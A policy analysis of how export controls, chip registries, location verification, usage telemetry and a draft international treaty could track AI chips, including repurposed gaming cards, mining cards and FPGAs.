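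The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a separate exception for approved companies. US-headquartered companies can ship to their own operations in the first five countries without a license if they report each month who received the chips, the number of chips and their TPP. These reports could fill part of the gap in records after a chip leaves the factory, but only for the first delivery in those five countries.

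BIS now says its 2023 rules already required a license where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center's computing power, and it has told companies that got this wrong to report themselves. BIS may face a legal challenge over this reading. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the assumption that it needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote access to computing power.

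### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon take a direct part in chip export decisions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses for China and other countries of concern. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution. The process copies the way Congress reviews major arms sales.

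The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes the dispute that followed among Republicans, in which critics argued that the bill would take control of chip exports away from President Trump, and the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House later added provisions on Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centers, which could also give the November rule firmer legal support.

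By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defense package, along with the Chip Security Act, on smuggling, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on December 3. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

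The act would mainly affect new data-center chips such as the H200. Reviewing licenses would not make it easier to track hardware that needs no license, such as the RTX 4090D, old mining cards and most FPGAs. If Congress blocked sales of better chips, this hardware might become slightly more attractive to Chinese buyers.

### Chips at home and chips already abroad

Export rules apply when goods leave the United States, move between other countries or change hands inside a foreign country. They do not cover what Americans do with chips inside the country. A company in Texas can fill a warehouse with H100s or gaming cards without telling BIS. National Law Review notes that even the new limit on renting to Chinese companies does not cover data centers in the US, because nobody has exported the chips inside them.

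The rules apply widely abroad, but enforcing them there depends on someone applying for a license or admitting to a violation. Reselling an H100 within China legally requires a license, but smugglers do not apply for one, and BIS has no general right to inspect the sites where smuggled chips are running. The November rule can put pressure on a large data center in Malaysia, which needs new chips and support from US suppliers, but it has little influence over an owner who needs neither.

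### Whether to keep the data-center distinction

The exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centers spares many ordinary buyers from the license requirement. The RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, has a TPP of about 1,900 and a chip area of about 295 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.3. Without the exemption, it would need the same kind of license as an H100. The American chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), has already objected that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS has since abolished, applied to consumer products as well as data-center chips.

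The same chip can be legal or illegal to export depending on how its maker sells it. Nvidia used one chip design for two products for China, the RTX 4090D gaming card and the L20 data-center GPU. It cut the L20 to a TPP of about 1,900 to keep it under the density limits for data-center chips, but could leave the RTX 4090D at about 4,700. The gaming card therefore has about two and a half times the L20's arithmetic speed. Nothing about the gaming card stops a data center from buying it, and Chinese technology companies have reportedly bought gaming cards for AI in large numbers.

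Replacing the distinction with a purely technical limit would not solve the problem, because manufacturers design products to fit technical limits. CSET lists the L20, the H20 and the L2 among the chips that Nvidia cut down for China. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the threshold of 2,400, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, just under 1,600. The L20's density is 3.1, just under 3.2. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which makes it very good at running models. In April 2025, the US government had to tell Nvidia separately that it needed a license for the H20.

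The current combination of a gaming exemption and a performance ceiling of 4,800 is better than either test alone. The exemption protects most gamers, and the ceiling prevents a company from selling something like an H100 as a gaming card. A memory limit could strengthen the rule, since a card with far more memory than games need is probably for AI. IAPS's proposal that manufacturers separate their gaming and data-center products more clearly would also make AI cards easier to identify.

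But a fixed ceiling becomes harder to defend as gaming cards improve. The RTX 5080, the next card down from the RTX 5090, already has a TPP of about 3,600, and a successor a third faster would reach 4,800. BIS would then have to either raise the ceiling, which would let more capable chips go to China without notice, or start processing paperwork for popular gaming cards.

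## Would chip registries and location checks reach this hardware?

A registry could cover most new data-center GPUs, because only a few companies design and make them. Location checks could confirm roughly where the newest ones are. Neither would help much with gaming cards, old mining cards or FPGAs. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense package, exempts gaming cards. Researchers are testing ways to measure how hard a GPU is working and to control which jobs an FPGA runs. These methods could work on more kinds of chip, but only if the owner cooperates.

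### How a registry would work

A chip registry records who owns which chips and where they are. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and records the first buyer in the registry. The seller and the buyer both report every later sale, so the registrar can investigate when a report is missing or the two don't match. Inspectors visit some owners and compare the chips on site with the registry entries.

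Inspectors can audit a chip registry by checking a random sample. Suppose a company has registered 1,000 GPUs at one site but has secretly sold 100 of them. If an inspector asks to see 30 chips picked at random from the registry, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. If the company has sold only 10, the chance drops to 26%, and the inspector would have to check about 260 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. This kind of audit can't detect chips that were never registered.

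In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) gave an early and detailed plan for tracking chips so that governments could check compliance with agreed rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory for inspectors to examine later, and supply-chain monitoring would stop anyone from collecting large numbers of untracked chips. The plan covers specialized AI chips and excludes consumer devices. A year later, Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry, also focused on AI chips for data centers, in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report all transfers.

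CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each exported AI chip should be, however many times it changes hands. The organization could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a similar record, but only for data-center products. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could reach further, since repurposed hardware can count as AI chips under it, but it focuses mainly on clusters.

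### New chips, old stock and rebuilt cards

Chips are easiest to register before their first sale. So few companies design and make advanced AI chips that a regulator could get nearly all the identifiers from a handful of them.

Many older chips would be easy to add to a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten could match more than three-quarters of AI chips to particular companies, and most of those companies have little reason to refuse. The rest would be harder to add, and any owner with something to hide would not register. But older chips become less important over time. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a registry opened would provide 40% of the total after one year and about 6% after three.

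Private resale is a bigger problem for gaming cards than for data-center GPUs, because the first buyer is often an individual who bought the card in a shop. A registry would have to make that person report a sale to a stranger, and an inspector would have to visit homes to check. The registry would also need many entries to cover little compute. Ethereum's old mining cards, for example, would have needed almost as many entries as all the AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, to cover only about 2% of the world's AI compute.

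Registries could also lose track of rebuilt cards. When a Chinese factory moves the processor from an RTX 5090 to a new circuit board, any serial number on the old board stays behind, so a registry would have to record an identifier inside the processor itself. Even then, an inspector would need a way to read it, and the factory would have to report the change.

### Timing a signed reply

A registry entry gives the place where a chip should be, and location verification tests whether it is there. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key, which proves which chip it is, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

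maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,500 km away, because light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. An answer within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still.

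A slow reply proves much less. A 20-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou as well as Malaysia. The reply can be slow even if the chip is where it should be, because light travels about a third slower in fiber-optic cable than in empty space, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 3 milliseconds, it adds 450 km to the limit. To find out whether the chip is in the right place, a regulator would have to try a closer server or send an inspector.

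Location checks are harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 135 km from China, so a server there could rule China out only if the chip replied in less than a millisecond. Some of the smuggled shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam.

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged this kind of timing the most promising approach. GPS is less suitable because its signals often can't get through data center walls and are not secure enough against false readings, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* CSET compared timing with inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips. It concluded that timing was the most robust of these, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

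Timing checks also give owners some privacy. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing. But a 1,500 km circle around Singapore contains all of peninsular Malaysia, so the check would not detect a sale of GPUs from one Malaysian company to another. It can help enforce a ban on exports to China but cannot keep a record of owners up to date.

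### What a chip needs in order to answer

To take part in a location check, a chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy, software or firmware that signs replies with the key, and a network connection. The regulator also needs a list of the chips that should reply. Without that list, nobody would notice an old card that never replied.

Nvidia already sells a service, Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this. A small program on the server sends Nvidia data about the server's GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the service estimates location partly from communication delays. According to Nvidia, it supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-center chips. But it offers attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and its configuration is unaltered, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

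The table shows which hardware Fleet Intelligence supports, and which hardware the Chip Security Act would cover on export under a June 2026 text.

| Hardware | Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, B200 | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| H100, H200 | Yes | No | Covered |
| A100 (2020) | No | No | Covered |
| RTX 5090 | No | No | Exempt as a gaming card |
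| CMP 170HX mining card | No | No | Not covered |
| Alveo V80 FPGA card | No | No | Not covered |

The RTX 5090 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200, so Nvidia might be able to offer a similar service for it. But few gamers would want to install software that reports where their computer is, and a law requiring it would be hard to justify.

An engineer can use the reconfigurable part of an FPGA to build a circuit that signs replies, but the circuit lasts only until someone loads a different file. A regulator could rely on the chip's identity only if it came from fixed circuitry or if someone trustworthy controlled what the owner could load.

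Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware rather than by a stored key, partly because they think a determined owner might be able to extract a key. In small tests, they recognized the same GPU with up to 100% accuracy. The method could in principle identify older cards too, but someone would first have to record each card's fingerprint, and a registry of millions of cards would be much harder to search reliably than a small test set.

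### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of showing that AI chips have not ended up in a forbidden country. The details here come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defense bill on June 28. The final wording may differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised versions in November, though Eastland's sources say the changes to the three chip bills in the package were minimal.

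The bill covers chips under export-control code 3A090, computers under 4A090, and similar items. It excludes products that their makers have not designed or marketed for data centers, and requires the Commerce Department to keep adjusting the definition to preserve that exclusion. The RTX 5090 is therefore exempt, even though 3A090 covers it. The bill also exempts chips that mainly direct network traffic and CPUs, including the Xeons that 3A090 appears to cover by accident. It does not mention FPGAs. It would cover a data-center FPGA fast enough for 3A090, but the V80 is far too slow.

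Commerce would have a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

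An earlier text from the House Select Committee on China defined the mechanism much more loosely, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure.

The requirement would apply again when an owner sends a chip to another country or transfers it within a foreign country, so a used H100 that one Malaysian company sells to another could need a mechanism too. This is the bill's most useful provision for second-hand hardware, though it depends on the seller obeying the law. Companies that account for their own chips would also have to keep control of repair and disposal, two of the points at which chips most easily drop out of the records.

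Commerce could demand information about chips and their users from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing them. It could use this information to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but it would not have to. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC would have no duty to add a mechanism to chips that another company designed. The law would also not apply to chips inside the United States.

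Huizenga's June text is weaker than the version a House committee passed in March. Under the March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce's final rule must require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country. Under the June text, the rule "may include" that requirement. Failed checks are a location system's main output, so a rule that didn't require companies to report them would lose much of its value.

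The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that the committee backed the bill 42 to 0. The bill is now set to be included in the defense package, which Eastland reported on December 4 that congressional leaders could release within days. If the bill becomes law this month, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027.

### Arguments over the Act

Opponents doubt that tracking will work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers that are part of complicated and often opaque systems. In March SIA, the US chipmakers' trade association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

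Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes the interview, Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it.

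On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US must install Fleet Intelligence so that Nvidia can confirm the identity and location of their GPUs during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. But 100,000 GPUs are only about 0.5% of the AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, and Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

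There is also a conflict of interest when the company that sells the chips checks where they went. CSET recommends that a third party approved by BIS run the servers instead.

The security objection is that a tracking mechanism could let someone spy on a chip or switch it off. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not allow Commerce to require a kill switch. Huizenga's text also rules out requiring location checks that need new hardware, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

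That answers the objection to this bill, but critics can reasonably worry about later requirements. IAPS wrote in 2024 that regulators might one day combine location checks with ways to lock or slow down a chip remotely. Commerce couldn't require this unless Congress changed the law, but a foreign customer may not trust Congress to keep the law as it is.

Companies that follow the rules would do most of the work, because smugglers wouldn't report their chips. A small cloud company in Malaysia might have to install software, admit inspectors and explain every network failure that makes a check inconclusive. The June text lets Commerce decide which mechanisms to require and vary them by region and company. It therefore only partly fits the CAIS Action Fund's claim that companies can choose a method that suits them, such as inspections for data centers with no internet connection. Exporters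 might benefit, because Commerce must consider whether chips with a mechanism deserve looser export rules. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burden US competitiveness too much and certain other conditions are met.

CSET found that location verification could be deployed at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Timed replies become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET thinks the system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention. This modest case for the bill is more convincing than the claim that tracking would stop smuggling.

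Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. Inspections would only be "periodic", which could give an owner time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors also make random or short-notice visits. The bill is also slow, giving Commerce two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman also wants the record of chips to be compulsory, because it could later help verify a treaty. Of the three concerns, this seems the most important for resold chips, since an inspector can't look for a missing chip without knowing that it should be there.

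### Measuring use without trusted hardware

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing. Cloud companies can already tell a good deal about their customers' work from power use, network traffic and activity inside the chip. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the cloud companies in that setting were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. A cloud company's data also doesn't cover chips that other people own.

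Several researchers have proposed building meters into chips to count the operations they perform. One design would put 10,000 security circuits on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari reports estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop the meters and another 4 years before enough chips have them, or roughly 5 to 8 years in all. Cards that people already own would never get one. The H100 has counters for operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they can't be trusted if the owner has reason to change the figures.

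*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether GPU use can be checked without trusted parts. A tester sends the GPU a fresh puzzle, then checks the answer and the time it took. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

One of the puzzles is a large matrix multiplication, the type of calculation that dominates AI work. Multiplying two 16,384 by 16,384 matrices takes 2 × 16,384³, or about 8.8 trillion, operations. At peak speed, an H100 would need about 9 milliseconds and an RTX 5090 about 42. The tester can check the result using random combinations of its rows and columns, which takes about 1/5,000 of the arithmetic needed to repeat the multiplication.

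The tester repeats this many times and compares the average with a limit:

maximum average time per round = 1 ÷ required rounds per second

If the tester requires 100 rounds per second, each round must finish within 10 milliseconds. An idle H100 would pass, but one giving half its capacity to another job would take about 18 milliseconds and fail.

Monfared and colleagues also use two other timed puzzles. One requires many parallel attempts, as in cryptocurrency mining, and the other requires steps that must be done in order. A fourth test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory. An RTX 5090 can read 30 gigabytes from its memory in about 17 milliseconds, but would need almost half a second to fetch them through the PCI Express slot. A long delay suggests that something else is filling the memory.

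The team ran the tests alongside realistic work, such as a language model answering questions, and found that changes in timing revealed meaningful patterns of use. They present the timing changes as rough indicators, not proof. The tests use a lot of power while they run, and they show that a GPU is busy but not what it is doing.

In principle, the same puzzles could work on a gaming card or an A100, because they don't depend on a key or special firmware. That makes them better suited to old hardware than a built-in meter. But somebody has to connect the card to the tester, so the puzzles can be used to check a declared cluster of gaming cards but not to find a hidden one.

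### Approving jobs on an FPGA

An FPGA can include a circuit that blocks unapproved work from starting. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built one for small chips that combine a processor with reconfigurable logic. Normally, software on the processor starts a calculation by writing a few settings to the accelerator, such as the location of the weights and the size of the matrices. The accelerator then runs with whatever settings it receives, even if a fault or an attacker has changed one.

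With WADJET, a separate circuit board approves each job before it runs. The board encrypts the full list of the job's 12 settings, adds a sequence number and a tag that only a holder of the secret key can produce, and sends the package to the processor. The processor passes it to a gate that is the only route to the accelerator. The gate starts the job only after checking the whole package and confirming that the sequence number is newer than any it has accepted. In a software model, a simpler check of each setting separately let through jobs that mixed settings from two approved jobs, while the gate stopped them all.

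El-Hadedy tried the gate with a language model on a Zynq-7020 chip. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had changed or sent again. A mathematical proof covers the part of the circuit that releases jobs, for every possible input. The gate adds about 10 microseconds to each job. One pass through the model takes 210 jobs, so the gate delays each pass by around 2 milliseconds.

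WADJET protects a device from its own software, and using it to oversee AI would be much harder. The design assumes that someone trustworthy controls the chip's secret key, reset and configuration, but an ordinary owner of an FPGA card controls all three. The gate also approves a calculation by its size and the addresses of its data, and it is hard to tell from these whether the model is dangerous. A regulator could use something similar in a data center where it already supervised the equipment, but not on a card that someone bought second-hand and set up alone.

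## Could rules based on total computing capacity catch what chip lists miss?

A rule can cover repurposed hardware if it measures the combined capacity of a group of chips instead of listing chip types. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. That would include a group of 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards or 41 of AMD's V80 FPGA cards. These groups are much harder to find than to define. Researchers using public information can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, over 600 times the treaty's limit, but the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

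### What the draft agreement would require

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The US and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. No government has adopted the draft, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

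The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Two of the runs that pooled scattered computers, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, were in the range that would need approval.

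Inspectors can't check a training run in a building they don't know about, so the agreement also sets a limit on hardware. It applies to any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,184) or a combined memory above 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count together if any one of these is true:

- they are in the same place
- the links between their host computers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total
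- they are networked to work on the same job

Three servers with eight H100s each would therefore need monitoring if they were in the same building, even with no cable between them.

The number 16 comes from the time a cluster would need to reach the training thresholds:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved)

If 16 H100s ran 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, an assumption Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner below the limit could therefore do a small training run without telling anyone, but a banned one would be impractical. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1,000 years.

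Cost was also a factor in setting the limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old game consoles. Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce, but they say the technical body might later have to lower it to 8.

Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s at 16-bit precision, and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both figures ten times higher. Even under *A Narrow Path*, the stricter of these two plans, a company could own more than 200 RTX 5090s without a license.

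### Why the agreement also limits memory

The first version of the agreement limited only speed. A colleague of the drafters at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, later found a gap. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the 25-gigabit test was meant to distinguish AI clusters from other computers, because AI hardware normally has faster links and almost no home has an internet connection that fast. But newer training methods need so little communication that sites with slow connections can work together. The first version already prohibited this because it covered chips networked to work on the same job, but the prohibition is hard to enforce if each site is small enough to escape registration.

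Limiting memory helps because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an owner could put many of them in one place without reaching the speed limit. A memory limit also restricts the size of the model, since every site in a DiLoCo pool has to hold the whole model. At about 10 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with 128 billion parameters.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the figures could be some way off, though it is more certain that the change raises both the cost and the number of sites.

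The memory limit also affects people who only want to run models, although the agreement does not ban that. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, so holding all of it in accelerator memory would require a monitored cluster. The older Kimi K2.5, at about 500 gigabytes, would fit in an unmonitored one.

### The limit in gaming cards, mining cards and FPGAs

The conversion takes two divisions:

cards needed by speed = 253,184 ÷ TPP of one card

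cards needed by memory = 1,280 ÷ gigabytes on one card

An RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285 and 24 gigabytes of memory, so 48 cards exceed the speed limit and 54 exceed the memory limit. Exceeding either limit is enough to require monitoring.

| Hardware | TPP | Memory | Cards that exceed the speed limit | Cards that exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
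| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| CMP 170HX mining card | About 800 | 8 GB | About 320 | 161 |
| Alveo V80 FPGA card | About 560 | 32 GB | About 450 | 41 |

Gaming cards reach the limit at a lower price than H100s. At the current price of about $5,000 each, 38 RTX 5090s cost $190,000. But TPP overstates how fast they can train, because it is based on the card's speed when it keeps running totals in 16 bits. An H100 trains about six times as fast as an RTX 4090 at peak, so the training speed of 47 RTX 4090s is closer to that of 8 H100s than 16. They would need at least two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴, and slow links between them would add to that time. The limit is therefore stricter on gaming cards than on H100s, which seems sensible for hardware that is harder to trace.

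The rule is far stricter on FPGAs. Forty-one V80s would cost about $390,000 and have a combined TPP equal to only 1.5 H100s. At half their peak floating-point speed, 40 of them would need about 11 months to reach 10²² FLOP and 90 years to reach 10²⁴. They pose very little risk for training, though they have about as much memory bandwidth as 10 H100s and could generate text for many separate users. If the only aim were to prevent large training runs, a regulator could safely allow more FPGAs than this.

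The number of old mining cards needed to reach the agreement's limits depends on which type of memory counts. MIRI's account describes a limit on high-bandwidth memory, but the agreement's own text refers to accelerator memory in general. Most graphics cards use a cheaper type of memory. If only high-bandwidth memory counted, a miner with 8-gigabyte cards that each perform 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second could have about 790 before reaching the speed limit. Under the broader wording, 161 would exceed the memory limit. Bitcoin machines would not count under either wording, because no number of them can run a neural network.

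Capacity limits can also catch ordinary servers that nobody wants to monitor. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, a server processor, has a TPP of about 3,040, so 42 ordinary servers with two of these processors each exceed the speed limit. Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to apply to any chips above the limit that could be configured to train or run AI, and these processors can do both. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would have to include or exclude a great many ordinary server rooms.

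The location test creates a similar problem for gaming cards. Read literally, it would cover an e-sports arena with 48 RTX 4090s, a university computer lab or an animation studio, even if every card were in a separate computer. An annex could exempt sites like these, but an inspector would then need a way to tell a real animation studio from a company that only claims to be one.

Under this rule, every site in the Covenant-72B pool would have needed monitoring even if it had worked alone, because each had at least eight B200s, with a combined TPP of 288,000. Most members of the Pluralis-8B pool had much less hardware. The rule would still have covered that pool because its members worked on the same job and together had the equivalent of about 40 H100s, but an inspector who visited one of them might have seen only a computer with a gaming card.

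### Loose, broken and surplus chips

Countries in the agreement would have 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. They would then give the technical body a list of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Large data centers could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

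This would be reasonable to ask of a small AI company, which may already rent computers in someone else's data center, but it makes no sense for an e-sports arena, whose customers need the graphics cards in front of them.

Chips outside any covered cluster could stay where they are. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and notice when somebody is assembling a new cluster. One RTX 5090 is 0.42 of an H100, so a gamer's purchase of a single card would not count, but an order for three would. Scher and colleagues considered registering all such chips and sales but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to be missing once inspectors have listed those in clusters.

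That expectation is plausible for H100s but much less so for gaming cards, most of which have never been in a cluster. A list of clusters would leave out the millions of cards in homes and shops, and someone could buy second-hand cards from many sellers without any single sale being large enough to monitor.

The agreement is stricter about broken and surplus chips. It would count them as working chips until the technical body had certified their destruction, and it would ban salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. This would stop the repair trade from supplying untracked hardware. The same rules would apply to Chinese factories that move processors from gaming cards to new circuit boards, if regulators treated those cards as AI chips.

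Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken AI chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them in. They also want investigators to watch the repair shops and smuggling networks through which chips could reach unmonitored clusters. Both ideas suit data-center GPUs, which are valuable enough to justify the paperwork. Certifying the destruction of every broken gaming card would take enormous effort and remove very little compute.

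### Should consumer chips be exempt?

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are secure processors, attached to AI chips, that could prove what the chips are doing or stop them from breaking agreed rules. In *Part III* of a study of these guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, as long as governments made reasonable efforts to stop anyone from stockpiling gaming cards or using them for large-scale computing.

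Aarne and Petrie think there are probably too few gaming GPUs in the world to build a stockpile that matters, and that anyone buying a large share of them would be easy to notice. The evidence is mixed. Chinese technology companies reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs for AI in one year, so the supply can support very large purchases. The purchases did become public, as Aarne and Petrie would predict, but inspectors can't use a total reported in the press to work out which buildings the cards are in.

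They also expect governments and large companies to avoid gaming cards, because data center inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon find any large-scale use. If more certainty were needed, inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers. This would be a cheap check on new cards but would not help with second-hand ones.

Criminals and terrorists could still use a few gaming cards to run or fine-tune models. Aarne and Petrie consider this tolerable because secure hardware would keep such groups from getting the most powerful models. That depends on developers keeping those models secret. The best downloadable models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a small group with a few cards may not need to steal a closed model.

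A stronger argument is that if a handful of gaming cards turned out to be dangerous, governments could not realistically collect the millions already sold. Restricting new cards would do little to stop people who could use old ones, and would make cards harder for everyone else to get. Aarne and Petrie would instead rely on police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI. They also mention a small tax on features such as fast networking, which could encourage manufacturers to sell more limited devices, like game consoles that make it hard to run unapproved software.

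Because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, Scher and colleagues count computing capacity regardless of what a chip was sold for. They also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it doesn't go away when those chips become a smaller share of the world's total.

The two plans are more similar in practice than they sound. Scher and colleagues' agreement would let a person own 37 RTX 5090s without monitoring, and Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors look for stockpiles of chips that lack secure processors. The plans differ mainly on cases like a room of 100 gaming cards, which the agreement would require the owner to declare and Aarne and Petrie would probably leave alone unless it was part of something much larger.

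Like Sastry and colleagues, Aarne and Petrie expect the developers with the most compute to stay ahead, so an agreement only has to govern the frontier as it moves. Scher and colleagues, however, worry about any model above a fixed level of capability, and if they are right, exempting gaming cards becomes riskier each year.

Six months before the agreement came out, Barnett and Scher (2025) listed two unanswered research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: whether gaming GPUs and ordinary processors could be repurposed for dangerous AI development, and what share of the world's compute they make up. Nobody can set a well-founded exemption without answering both.

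### Privacy and cost

Monitoring small clusters means looking into more private places. Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would not be morally desirable even if it worked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that pools of gaming GPUs could cause major problems for verification, and that preventing them could cause major problems for privacy.

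Some methods intrude more than others. A security camera pointed at a rack of servers shows only whether someone moves the chips. Rerunning part of an owner's work to check what the chips were used for may require access to private code and data. An owner of 50 gaming cards might accept the camera but has good reason to object to the other methods, especially if the cards are at home.

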